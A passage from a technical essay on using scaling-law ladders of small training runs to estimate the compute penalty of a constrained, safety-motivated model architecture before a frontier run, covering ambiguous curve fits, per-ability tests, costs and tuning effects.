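| Different scaling exponents (straight line) | 1.14 | Under 1% | 1.02 |
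| Fixed-size module plus a constant penalty | 1.20 | 2% | 1.15 |
| Constant penalty | 1.26 | 6% | 1.22 |
| Fixed-size module plus a higher irreducible loss | 1.26 | 4% | 1.32 |

The fixed-size module's overhead shrinks by a factor of about 3.2 per rung. In the last row, the module adds 25% to compute at the lowest rung, and the irreducible loss is 0.004 nats higher.

The measured 1.15 at 10²³ FLOP lies within the range of the forecasts, so the developer has no reason to stop. It fits the straight line best, but a single noisy pair can't rule out the other three curves. The straight line would lead the developer to adopt the design, while the others would lead it to refuse. A developer who fitted only one curve would have made a confident decision that depended on which curve it chose.

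A simple rule is to adopt the design if every curve that fits within the noise stays below the limit and the benefit holds on every rung, reject it if every such curve exceeds the limit, and otherwise keep testing or change the design. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) offers a systematic way to find the curves that fit. It establishes the lowest possible fitting error and accepts laws within a tolerance of it, to show how widely the acceptable laws differ.

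The example is undecided under this rule. Training another pair of models at 10²⁴ FLOP would help, since the straight line predicts a penalty of 1.08 there and the other curves predict 1.16 to 1.22. But the pair would take 20% of the final run's compute. If the developer already plans to train an unconstrained model of that size, only the constrained model is extra, which halves the extra compute.

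Researchers can resolve some of the ambiguity without training any models. They can use a fixed-size module's parameter count to calculate the extra arithmetic it adds, then fit curves only to the rest of the penalty. If the calculated overhead is too small to explain the fall from 1.30 to 1.15, they can rule out the two module curves as fitted here.

The choice of fitting method matters as much with real data. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 small runs from Delphi to forecast seven larger ones. A plain Chinchilla fit missed by 0.149 nats on average, while the Marin team's own earlier forecast missed by 0.018. The Chinchilla fit's error is about 30 times the loss gap that must be measured at the top rung in the worked example.

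### Tests beyond the average loss

A design can pass a test based on average loss and still fail on an important ability. Microsoft AI scores its ladder on nearly 40 private text collections in five categories and combines the scores with fixed weights, giving code half the total. One alternative layout for its mixture of experts had an efficiency of 0.94 overall but 0.88 on general knowledge. These are penalties of 1.06 and 1.14, so with a limit of 1.10 the design would pass overall but fail on general knowledge. A safety test should therefore report a separate penalty for each important ability.

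On low rungs, the probability a model assigns to a correct answer is a better measure than accuracy. Microsoft AI points out that multiple-choice tests also measure whether a model can handle the format, a skill that often appears only at surprisingly large scale. Small formatting differences can also change scores on mathematics and code tests. Accuracy becomes useful on higher rungs, once the baseline scores well above chance and well below the maximum.

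The following tests cover failures that earlier experiments found late or missed:

- Long context. Use the longest documents that the finished model will handle, and include tasks that combine facts from several places. MiniMax's window hybrid scored close to the maximum on shorter texts.
- Reasoning. Use problems that need many dependent steps, where MiniMax's Lightning hybrid fell behind at scale.
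- Reinforcement learning. Give the top pair the same course of reinforcement learning and compare the gains, because pretraining scores did not reveal M1's precision problems.
- Stability. Record loss spikes and the growth of activations on every rung, and repeat a small pair at raised learning rates.
- Running cost. Measure compute per generated token, memory per conversation and actual speed. A looped model can match its baseline's training compute on paper and still serve fewer users.

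Testing stability also requires at least one long run. Marin reports that its 32-billion-parameter run had many more loss spikes than its 8-billion run or its trials at 70 billion. Size alone doesn't explain that pattern, so a short trial of a large model can't replace a run of realistic length. The top pair should use the final run's number of tokens per parameter and train for as many tokens as its compute allows.

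### What a ladder costs and who could pay

Some organizations outside the large companies could afford such tests. The example ladder uses 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter runs took roughly 5 × 10²² to 10²³ FLOP and cost about $100,000 each. At that rate, the ladder would cost about $300,000 to $650,000, before tuning, repeated seeds and reinforcement learning. Most university groups couldn't pay that, but a government institute, a large foundation or a consortium could.

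Marin has already worked publicly at this scale. Its seven larger Delphi runs, three at 10²¹ FLOP, three at 10²² and one at 10²³, used about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP in total. Repeating them for a second design would bring the total to 2.7 × 10²³, close to the total for the example's ladder.

Taking several measurements from each long run is a safe way to save compute. Merrill and colleagues took five, and Madsen and colleagues used a similar method. Madsen and colleagues also tried to save more compute by estimating the final loss without first lowering the learning rate to zero, but those estimates were inconsistent across model families and sizes, which a ladder has to compare. Researchers are still working out how best to use a test budget that can't reach the target scale, and *ScAn-Bench* compares methods for doing so.

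The test takes less compute for a developer that already has a ladder for its baseline, as Microsoft AI does. It would need to train only the constrained models, which would take about 1.6% of the final run's compute. Public or charitable funders could pay for the lower two rungs, which would cost roughly $110,000 to $230,000 at Allen-Zhu's rate, and publish every run. The developer could then train the top pair, because only it has the final run's training text and recipe.

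The inventors of a design want a low penalty, while a company that would rather not adopt it may be content with a high one. Registering the tuning budget, the curves and the limit in advance makes it harder for either to bias the result. Outsiders can then check the company's result on the top rung against the public forecast.

### Abilities that appear only at scale

A ladder of smaller runs can't rule out a surprise in the final run. *MLS-Bench* notes that there can always be a larger scale than the one researchers tested, and that its results can overturn the earlier ones. A constraint might block an ability that the baseline acquires only above 10²⁴ FLOP, and no pair in the example would show the difference.

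Forecasts of benchmark scores reduce this risk only a little. Marin predicts scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K by estimating the loss from compute, then the score from the loss. The second step relies on the relation between loss and score in ordinary models. Constrained models can score higher or lower than that relation predicts, as Tay and colleagues' Funnel Transformer and the looped models in *SMELT* did. A forecast for a constrained design therefore has to estimate the relation from constrained models.

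The objection is strongest for abilities that nobody has thought to test and weakest for those the constraint directly limits. For example, a cap on how far attention can reach may hurt retrieval, and a cap on hidden computation may hurt performance on problems with many steps. Researchers can design versions of those tasks simple enough for models on the middle rungs to solve, then increase the difficulty until the baseline begins to fail. If the constrained model fails at the same difficulty as the baseline on every rung, any unexpected cost at larger scale would have to come from an indirect effect.

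A developer can limit the remaining risk by using the constrained design in a smaller commercial model first, then in the frontier run, with an agreed point at which to fall back on the baseline. This would delay the safety benefit, but any large change carries the same uncertainty, including changes developers make for efficiency. Microsoft AI says the apparent benefits of new designs and datasets often diminish as compute grows, which is why it uses a ladder.

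### Penalties that reflect immature tuning or hardware

A new design is compared with an architecture that engineers have been improving since 2017, so its early penalty may overstate the lasting one. Microsoft AI usually measures efficiency in FLOP instead of time because the many speed improvements made to established architectures can make them look stronger than newer ones.

Efficiency in FLOP can differ greatly from efficiency in training time. When Microsoft AI put experts in every layer and added one expert shared by all tokens, the model had an efficiency of 1.03 in FLOP but 0.82 in training time, so it took roughly a quarter more time per operation than the company's own layout. Better software might close some of that gap, but the company had to train on the hardware and software it had, so it chose its own layout.

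The test should report a design's penalty in both FLOP and time. If a design passes in FLOP but fails in time, engineering work or different chips could make it viable, whereas faster software won't help a design that fails in FLOP. The distinction is especially important for weight-sparse models, whose penalty comes largely from running on chips built for dense arithmetic.

The effect of tuning is harder to separate from that of the design itself, but researchers can test whether tuning is finished by doubling the number of trial settings for both designs below the lowest rung. In the example, this takes another 0.16% of the final run's compute. If the penalty falls by more than the noise, the earlier figure was too high, and researchers should restart the ladder with the better settings. If the penalty doesn't change, immature tuning is less likely to explain it, though a new optimiser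 or initialisation could still change the result.

The team should fix the tuning budget in advance and name the developments that would justify a retest, so that supporters can't blame every bad result on the design's immaturity. These developments could include a chip with native support for sparse weights or a published recipe that lowers the penalty on the lowest rung by more than 5%. If one occurs, a rejected design would return to the lowest rung, where a new test takes about a thousandth of the final run's compute.
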